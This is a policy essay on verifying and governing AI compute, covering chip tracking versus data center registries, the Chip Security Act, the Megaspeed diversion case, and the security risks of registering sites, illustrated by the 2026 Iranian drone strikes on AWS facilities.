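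Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a certain size. To check it, each side might ask how many chips the other has, how they are connected, and how busy they are. But the answers could also show how fast the other country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Better AI analysis would make this worse, since a government could combine years of harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements, and electricity figures. A country therefore has to consider what a rival might later learn from its current reports using better software.

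He argues that this can become a loop. A country that fears spying shares less, so its rival is less sure that it is obeying the rules. The rival's politicians use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The history Baker describes shows that governments can sometimes escape this loop. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first agreements on long-range missiles because it feared espionage, so the two sides relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and inspections for long-range ones followed. The test ban is less encouraging, because the treaty has still not entered into force even though its global monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear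 tests.

Daley's remedy is to design checks so that a country can confirm exactly what each one reveals. He says governments should also test monitoring methods together before they take fixed positions in negotiations. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. He doesn't claim this would remove the problem. He assumes that each country wants early warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

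His argument is strongest against detailed records of what chips are doing. A list with the location and approximate capacity of the largest sites reveals much less, especially where satellite images already show them. But if it is updated often, even this list could show how quickly a country is building. Two rivals might do better to start by reporting broad capacity ranges every six months, and ask for exact figures only when a range doesn't match what they can see from outside.

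## Registering facilities compared with tracking chips

Nuclear inspectors keep a list of buildings and an account of the material inside them. A data center registry is like the list of buildings, while chip tracking is like the account of material because it records where each AI chip is from the factory onward.

### The case for following chips and the case for listing sites

Chip tracking begins at the most concentrated part of the industry. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC for packaging advanced AI chips at a comparable scale. So few factories are involved that officials could record every new chip before it reached a buyer.

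Tracking also works for clusters of any size. A registry with a 1 MW threshold would miss an office with 300 H100s, and it would no longer show where servers were once their owner moved them out of a registered hall. A chip record would still have an entry for each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which tracking fails, though they note that someone who needs only a few chips can more easily steal them, for example in transit.

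The main advantage of registering facilities is that there are far fewer of them than chips. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, while the number of advanced AI chips has passed 20 million. A facility registry also covers chips sold years ago, since their owners only have to count them. A chip registry that opened in 2027 would have no entries for those chips unless the owners declared them, so for older chips it would depend on owners' honesty as much as a facility registry does.

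Inspectors can also walk into a building. A chip record lists a company name and perhaps an address, but inspectors still have to visit the site to check whether the record is right.

### Three ways to follow a chip

The simplest method is a **sales and ownership record**. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Shavit (2023) and others, describe following each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. The manufacturer would record the serial number and the first buyer. This record is good evidence of a sale but weak evidence of where the chip is now. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The compute researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*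 that smugglers often use a shell company that imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

Serial numbers are most useful when a chip is found somewhere it shouldn't be. In November 2026, Chinese filings for a bank loan listed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center as collateral. The rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack in late 2025 and had agreed not to resell it, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026). The trace identified the company to question, but it didn't show how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

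Transfer reports could fill that gap. Anyone who sold or moved a chip would report its new holder and address, much as a car owner reports a sale. If the seller and the buyer both had to report, officials would notice a chip that had left one company without arriving at another. They would miss the transfer if both agreed not to report it, because the records would still match.

A **location check** gets evidence from the chip itself. In the version based on signal delay, the subject of a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms) through fiber, so:

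Greatest possible distance = round-trip time in ms × 200 km / 2

If a chip replies over fiber to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 ms, it can be at most 400 km away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 ms. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key and put it in another device. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy.

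Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is still in Malaysia, but probably not which building it is in. Moving the chip 30 km farther from the server adds only 0.3 ms to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could hide. This method also can't locate a chip that is switched off, and it doesn't show who is using the chip.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has a tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program on the customer's servers collects data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works with chips from the H100's generation and the two that followed, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but can cryptographically confirm that the hardware is genuine only for the newer two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

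The tool was mostly voluntary at first. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to use it to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it during audits to show BIS where their chips are. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

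Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4 percent of the 7 million H100-generation and Blackwell chips it had shipped by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total now. The software also runs on servers the customer controls, so officials should be cautious about relying on it when they suspect the customer. Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers after delivery, which would provide a separate check.

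### The Chip Security Act

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to mandate either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exports of advanced AI chips. If the final text lets companies choose inventory monitoring, some might comply by counting chips regularly and never install a location check.

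Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the version of the bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would also require chipmakers to share credible information about diversion with the government. A chipmaker that found a suspicious gap during a site visit would then have to report it.

In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final version. According to Eastland's sources, his was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still had to pass the final version, as they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

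Two related bills were to go into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to them. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an updated version with a permanent ban. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

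An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires its own customers to use tracking, although a tool that works for cooperative customers could still fail against smugglers. More fundamentally, the Chip Security Act covers only exports, so it would not help officials keep track of chips in the United States, where most of the largest AI data centers are.

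### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba is one of its customers. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from the gap between the number of chips it imported and the number seen in its data centers. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. But Nvidia staff who visited the company's data centers saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator, which cites inventory details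 shared with US officials.

In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. US officials worried that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no conclusive evidence, according to New York Times reporting retold in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

These facts are consistent with smuggling, but also with a company buying chips faster than it could install them, or with visitors not seeing every hall. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* reports that the company said in late 2025 that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no evidence of illegal transfers. The ministry disputes this and says it "has never cleared" the company, according to CNA's *Malaysia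 says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every Megaspeed chip. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left the country, though customs officials were still checking.

The US government blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, which restricts its access to American technology but does not establish that it broke the law. Company records show $13.3 billion in deals, but they don't show who used the computing power or that any hardware went to China, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. The rack in Shanghai does not directly implicate Megaspeed either. The data center there has links to a former Megaspeed executive, but Gigabyte says its Malaysian customer is not one of the blacklisted companies.

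Better records could have narrowed the question much earlier. If half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells that needed 1.74 kW each and the other half were H100s that needed 1.2 kW each, running them all would take about 200 MW of IT power. The table shows what information each method could have added.

| Method | What officials could have learned | What they still wouldn't have known |
|---|---|---|
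| Facility registry with power and tenants | Whether Megaspeed had about 200 MW available | Which chips it had installed |
| Facility registry with tenants' chip counts | How many Blackwells Megaspeed claimed to have at each site | Whether the claim was true |
| Sales and ownership record | The serial numbers of the chips and their first buyers | Where the chips went next |
| Transfer reports | Where Megaspeed said it had moved or sold chips | Any moves it did not report |
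| Location checks | Which working chips were in the region | Where the boxed chips were, and who used the working ones |

The chip counts would probably have helped most, because officials could have compared them with customs records within weeks. If Megaspeed had declared 5,000 Blackwells, officials could have asked about the more than 60,000 others. If it had declared every chip, inspectors would have known how many to look for at each address.

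A list of tenants would have been useful too. Bridge Data Centres, a landlord in Malaysia, told lenders in February 2026 that it had given another company 68.4 MW of capacity once meant for Megaspeed. If that figure refers to IT power, the space could have held about 39,000 Blackwells. With an up-to-date registry, officials could have asked where Megaspeed now planned to run those chips.

None of these methods would have shown whether Chinese companies were using the chips remotely. That would have required customer records. Renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies was generally considered legal at the time.

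### When 5,000 chips move

Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 H100s in a registered data center in Malaysia. On March 1 it moves 5,000 of them to an unregistered warehouse 30 km away. The law requires the company to report a chip's new address within 14 days. The company also has 15 days after each quarter ends to declare how many chips it had at each site on the quarter's last day.

| What the company reports | Facility registry | Chip registry | When the gap appears |
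|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15,000 at the old site | 15,000 at the old site, 5,000 at the warehouse | By March 15, because no registered site matches the new address |
| Only the lower count at the old site | 15,000 at the old site | 20,000 at the old site | By April 15, when officials compare the two |
| Nothing | 20,000 at the old site | 20,000 at the old site | Only when other evidence turns up |

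The 5,000 chips need about 6 MW of IT power, so the warehouse's operator would also have to register the warehouse under any threshold below that. If the law required it, the operator of the old site would report that its tenant was using less space or power.

If nobody reported the move, the two registries would agree and both would be wrong. An inspection would probably expose it, since a quarter of the chips would be missing. Inspectors who checked ten servers at random would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Average electricity use at the old site might also fall by about a quarter. The drop would be easier to see by comparing new readings with the site's past readings than with an estimate based on its declared chips.

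If a company moved 5,000 chips to a warehouse, location checks would help for only a short time. The chips would stop replying when workers unplugged them, and that many going offline on the same day should prompt a call to the company. Once they were running in the warehouse, their replies might look the same as before. If they had gone to Shanghai instead, the first reply would show that they had moved, so a smuggler would keep them disconnected from the checking server. The law should therefore require owners to explain why chips have stopped replying for a long time.

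The landlord at the old site might also have a reason to speak up. US export controls apply to the chips wherever they are, so even a foreign operator that only houses a tenant's servers could be liable for a violation, according to Mondaq. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value involved, whichever is greater. For 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices, that would be about $312 million. The possible penalty gives landlords a reason to learn whose chips they house, but the rules would not apply to a lawful move within Malaysia.

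### Matching the two sets of records

Officials could compare the two registries in the way an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statements. For each country, they would calculate:

Unexplained chips = delivered − exported − destroyed − in storage or transit − declared at sites

Suppose chipmakers have delivered 500,000 chips to a country. Owners have exported 40,000 and destroyed 5,000, another 15,000 are in storage or transit, and operators have declared 430,000 at registered sites. The remaining 10,000 chips are unaccounted for.

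Those 10,000 chips could be in offices too small to have to register, or someone could have filed the paperwork late. Officials could look up the small owners in the chip registry and repeat the calculation the next quarter. The gap should shrink if late paperwork caused it and grow if chips are being steadily smuggled.

Officials would need to compare the number of chips of each type and check a sample of serial numbers at each large site, because a company could replace new chips with the same number of old ones without changing the total.

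They could also compare the records before a sale. Prosecutors allege that a trading company ordered 130 servers for a site in Taiwan that lacked the racks and power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Inspectors visited the site, but the sale went ahead. Of the first 74 servers, 16 allegedly went straight to China and the rest reached it through other countries. Requiring the seller to check the order against the site's registered power would have made the problem obvious. But the prosecutors also accuse managers at the suppliers of helping the scheme, so the warning should go to officials as well as the seller.

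Some chips would be missing from both registries, so comparing the two would not reveal them. The most immediate problem is chips bought before tracking began. An owner with 5,000 of these could leave them out of the chip registry and put them in an undeclared building. Investigators would find some of these owners through old sales records, but they have yet to trace roughly a million chips.

Nvidia's software leaves another gap because it covers only Nvidia's products, and other companies' chips provide up to 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A registry based on sales would miss the ones that are never sold, such as the many chips Google designs and uses in its own data centers. Counting chips as they leave the factory would include them.

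Chips made in China would be the hardest to include in a chip registry. The United States can't make Huawei report its production, and Huawei's chips would not appear in American export records. Koopmanschap and Barten's system would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track, but China would have to agree to that. Until China agreed, the United States would learn more about those chips from a Chinese declaration of sites than from any chip registry it could set up on its own.

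## Whether a list of sites would endanger them

If China or the United States declared its sites, it would also give the other a list of targets. Even a registry that one government keeps to itself carries some risk, because spies could steal it. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, so the danger of attack is not hypothetical.

### The objection

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, says large AI data centers may tempt China and Russia to steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems that armed forces and essential services rely on. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds the threat of intruders covertly gaining access to spy on AI systems or manipulate them.

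To choose a site today, an attacker has to combine satellite images, permits and news reports, which yield only estimates. With a stolen registry, an attacker could sort every site in the country by number of chips, see who rents space at each one and look up its backup generators. Someone who wanted a model's weights might find three sites that hold copies and pick the one with the weakest security.

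The damage would also last, because a company can't move a 300 MW campus the way it can change a stolen password. An attacker could also choose targets from the same record that officials would use to warn every site with a faulty cooling controller.

An international registry would give the most likely attackers a list of sites and keep it up to date. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues even lets members attack facilities as a last resort. For sites abroad, Brookings notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data, and that even close allies' laws do not always fit US interests. If an American company built a data center in the Gulf, the US government could not control who read the host country's registry.

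### What Iran hit

On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS confirmed the damage, according to a Reuters report (Rajan, 2026, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE and Bahrain facilities*). Drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press). *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives the same account. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike.

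AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and banks, payment firms and a delivery service reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in the affected region. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses in both countries.

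Iranian state media said the attackers chose the Bahrain site to find out how it supported enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security notes that it is unclear how bombing a building would reveal that, and that no public information shows whether the attacks affected US military operations. An Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware said classified government work stays in US-only facilities, although contractors' data might have been affected. Iran may therefore have acted on a poor guess about what was inside.

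Iran later claimed to have hit two more data centers in Bahrain. Public images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites showed damage at both, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon data centers hit in Iran strikes, satellite images show*, which relays a Bloomberg report. ICTbusiness identifies the sites as Zallaq and Askar. Bahrain's main telecom operator, Batelco, runs the Askar facility and hosts AWS equipment there, an arrangement similar to colocation.

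### Whether Iran needed a list

Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, and Iran has not explained how it found these. They were probably not hard to find. An IT professor told Chan that data centers of this kind are massive and difficult to hide.

About ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published its own list of targets. The list named Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Oracle, according to CBS News' *Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East*. TradingPedia's *Iran-Linked Media Flags Big Tech Sites as Regional Targets* (2026) reports that it covered about 30 sites, including the two UAE data centers that drones had already hit. Several of the sites were ordinary offices, so the list was a crude guide to where AI computing takes place.

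The best evidence about secrecy comes from Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, which Iran found even though its location was not public. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and boasted that nothing could be hidden from them. Two informed sources told Reuters that the map was right, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

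A registry could still be harmful. Iran may have spared some sites because it didn't know about them. It also has an intelligence service, which most saboteurs lack. In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. A searchable official list might help someone like him more than it would a government.

But amateurs already have lists too. On November 30, 2026, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to attack AI facilities under construction in the Middle East if the war resumed, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). Some Americans responded on social media by posting a map of US data centers and the addresses of ones near their homes. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) describes the posts as mostly jokes, but the addresses were real enough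 for an attacker to use.

### What a registry would add

The added risk depends on which facts a registry holds, and the ratings below are rough judgments.

| Item | What outsiders can already learn | Added risk if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Location, size and power of a large site | Usually a good estimate | Small |
| Location of a small or planned site | Often nothing | Moderate |
| Chip types and numbers | Rough figures for the largest sites | Small there, moderate elsewhere |
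| Tenants | The main user of some well-known sites | Moderate to large |
| Backup power and cooling | Equipment visible from above | Moderate |
| Which sites take over if another fails | Very little | Large |
| Guards, access systems and remote administrators | Very little | Large |
| Where model weights are and when training runs take place | Very little | Very large |

Listing the chip types at each site could help thieves choose targets. Brookings notes that an H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while some other AI chips are much harder to steal. An exact chip count would also show which small buildings are worth breaking into.

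A tenant's name can make an ordinary building a target. Iran, for example, treated the Askar site as Amazon's even though Batelco ran it. But Lawfare argues that companies handling the most advanced AI should at least know who their neighbors are, because a hostile tenant in a shared building could get close to their equipment. An official could warn one of these companies about a suspicious neighbor without publishing the list.

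Cooling and power equipment is an easy target because much of it stands outside. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), an analyst explains that an attacker can shut a site down by destroying some of its chillers, without touching the servers. Satellite images show the chillers, but not how much fuel the generators have or how long a replacement would take to arrive.

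The UAE attacks also show why information about the links between sites needs protection. AWS had prepared for the loss of one zone but not two. An attacker could learn which combination to hit from a registry that recorded which sites back each other up.

Weights and training schedules are the most sensitive items. A grid planner has little use for them, but someone trying to prevent dangerous training runs would want them. The security objection is therefore weak against a registry of power and addresses, but serious against one that follows AI development closely.

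Location may also become more sensitive. According to The Straits Times, UAE officials are likely to replace most of their planned 26-square-kilometer campus with sites across the country. They are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Satellites can't see into a mountain, so a registry entry for such a site would reveal much more than one for a desert campus. Brookings warns that even costly defenses may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, which gives governments another reason to hide some sites.

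### Whether rivals are safer when they know

Supporters of an international registry reply that knowing about sites can also prevent attacks. A government that can't see its rival's capacity may overestimate it, then build faster or strike first. It may also mistake a site that serves banks for a military one. An agreed list could correct both mistakes.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude. The exchanges have continued through several crises. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list, so the lists have worked better as a restraint on attacks than as a full inventory of what each side has.

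In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. That threat works only if each country knows roughly where the others' projects are. On this view, making a site impossible to find or attack could be destabilizing.

The counterargument is that no one can control how readers use a list. Rezaei spoke of economic targets, so proof that a site served banks might make it more attractive to Iran as a target. A country that thought it was about to lose the AI race could use a rival's declaration to plan a first strike. India and Pakistan also have a special reason not to attack each other's nuclear plants, since an attack could spread radioactive material across the border, which an attack on a data center would not do.

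Iraq's experience with UN weapons inspectors gives governments reason to fear that inspections could be used for spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. US and British forces had bombed Iraq the month before, and Iraq never let that inspection body back in.

In a reasonable first exchange, rivals would list the large sites that satellites can already see and promise not to attack them. This would correct many exaggerated fears and reveal few new targets. Rivals would need to trust each other much more before exchanging details of backup systems or tenants.

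### Ways to keep the list confidential

Under **tiered access**, officials see only what they need for their work. A grid planner might see a site's address and power, while an investigator sees chip counts. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex applies this need-to-know rule, and the OPCW sorts its confidential information into three levels. Tiered access hides problems that appear only when someone compares two levels, such as 20,000 chips in a hall with power for 10,000, so at least a few people need to see everything.

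Finland's bill would let public bodies and grid companies receive even confidential site details, but only those they need for their legal duties, according to Legal 500. Each added recipient makes the registry more useful but also creates another place from which it could leak. In Malaysia, the analyst Royce Tan wants a secure way for operators to report, so that officials can identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets, according to The Jakarta Post.

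**Separate storage** would put addresses in one database and contents in another, with a code number for each site. A third office would hold the key that links them. The Confidentiality Annex similarly requires the OPCW to store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as verification allows. Someone who stole only the contents database would learn that site 417 had 30,000 chips but not where it was. Separate storage works poorly for the largest sites, because anyone could recognize Colossus 2 from its 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It also slows officials down in an emergency, when they need both databases at once.

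Governments can instead **publish only totals**, as Finland plans to do every quarter. Totals still help with energy planning, but residents can't use them to judge a project next door, and journalists can't use them to spot a missing site. Totals can also unintentionally reveal the capacity of a single site. If a region's total rises from 900 to 1,150 MW in a quarter when only one site opened, readers can work out that the new site has 250 MW. Officials would need to combine regions or delay publication whenever a total covered too few sites.

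A **sealed declaration** would let a state commit to a list without showing it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed this for nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). For data centers, each country would write an entry for every site and send its rival only the entry's hash, the short digital fingerprint described earlier. If the rival later became suspicious of a campus, it could demand to see that site's entry. The country would have to reveal an entry that matched one of the hashes or admit it had not declared the site.

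The entry would also need a random number of at least 128 bits to prevent the rival from guessing its contents. With 100,000 possible addresses and 10,000 possible chip counts, there are only a billion combinations, and without the random number a single modern GPU could hash them all in seconds.

Sealing the declarations protects the sites well but removes much of the reason for having a list. The rival can't add up the other side's capacity or see it grow. It can check only sites it already suspects, and every challenge reveals what its intelligence agencies have found. Sealed declarations therefore make the most sense for the few sites that governments would otherwise refuse to declare.

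An exemption from public information requests stops journalists and competitors from obtaining entries through the courts, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors. Unlike the EU's blanket exemption, a narrow one covering only backup systems, tenants and security would let outsiders check addresses and power figures.

Penalties for leaks give officials a reason to be careful. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and in serious cases the organization's head can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution. But penalties do little against foreign hackers, and they may frighten an honest official out of reporting that the registry is hiding a dangerous site. A leak law should therefore protect reports to an inspector general or a legislative committee.

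### The American law on chemical accidents

The United States faced a similar choice in 1999. About 15,000 facilities that held dangerous chemicals had to send the EPA risk plans with worst-case accident scenarios, including how many people each could affect. The FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search the scenarios for the deadliest target. The EPA decided against putting them online, but anyone could still have requested electronic copies and posted them.

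Congress passed a law that August restricting access to the scenarios, and the government set the detailed rules a year later. People can read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms, where they must show identification and can take notes but not make copies. Each person can see scenarios for sites near their home or work, plus up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country. An official who deliberately discloses the restricted information faces a fine but not prison.

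The rules let a worried resident learn about a nearby plant, but they make it hard to build a national list of targets, and just as hard for honest researchers to study all the sites. At ten sites a month, one person would need 125 years to read about all 15,000.

The EPA also set up a service that told people whether an address might be inside a facility's danger zone, without revealing the scenario. A data center registry could similarly tell a resident whether a registered site was within 5 km. Officials would have to limit the number of searches, or someone could map every site by submitting thousands of addresses.

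The 1999 law restricted the analysis that would have shown an attacker where to do the most harm. It did not make the plants' names and addresses secret, since these were hard to hide anyway. An equivalent rule for data centers would make the locations of large sites public but restrict details of their weak points.

### Letting inspectors in

Inspectors can leak secrets too, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state limit what they see during a challenge inspection. Under these managed access rules, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also let inspectors pick a set number of rooms at random instead of opening the whole building. If it keeps them out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

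Most of these measures would work in a data center, except for logging off the computers, because inspectors need to check them. The host could cover network diagrams and customers' names while its own technician queried selected chips for their serial numbers. Choosing which rows of servers to inspect at random would keep most of the building out of view. Suppose a hall has 200 rows and the operator has hidden undeclared chips in 20 of them. Inspectors who chose 20 rows at random would have about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one with undeclared chips, and they would not see the other 180 rows.

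Another useful rule comes from nuclear safeguards, which let a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises as long as IAEA inspectors can return to read them. The IAEA then has no copy of them for a hacker to steal, but its staff have to travel and can't easily compare sites. The host might also change a document between visits, though a hash taken at the first visit would expose the change.

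### Leaks and break-ins

Confidential lists have leaked in several ways. In 2009, the US Government Printing Office accidentally put online a 266-page draft of the country's declaration to the IAEA. It described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites, and one map showed where a plant in Tennessee stored highly enriched uranium. The president had sent the document to Congress, and the office published it as it would any other congressional paper.

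Hackers also broke into a system used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in January 2024. It held high-risk chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, the kind of information that would be most dangerous in a data center registry. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken data but warned companies that the hackers might have seen it.

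International bodies are obvious targets for the countries they inspect. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for inspectors. A country that knows what inspectors suspect can hide it better, which is a different danger from sabotage. Insiders also leak information. A 2020 investigation found that two former OPCW inspectors had breached confidentiality over a disputed chemical attack in Syria.

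Companies do not always keep such lists secret either. In 2018, WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from 2015 with the addresses of more than 100 data centers in nine countries. The leak did not force Amazon to abandon those sites, and a leaked government list of addresses would probably do limited harm too.

A leaked security plan would be much worse than a leaked list of sites, but a registry does not need to hold security plans. Officials can require each operator to write a plan, keep it at the site and show it to inspectors there. A hacker who broke into the registry would then learn that the plan existed but would not see its contents.
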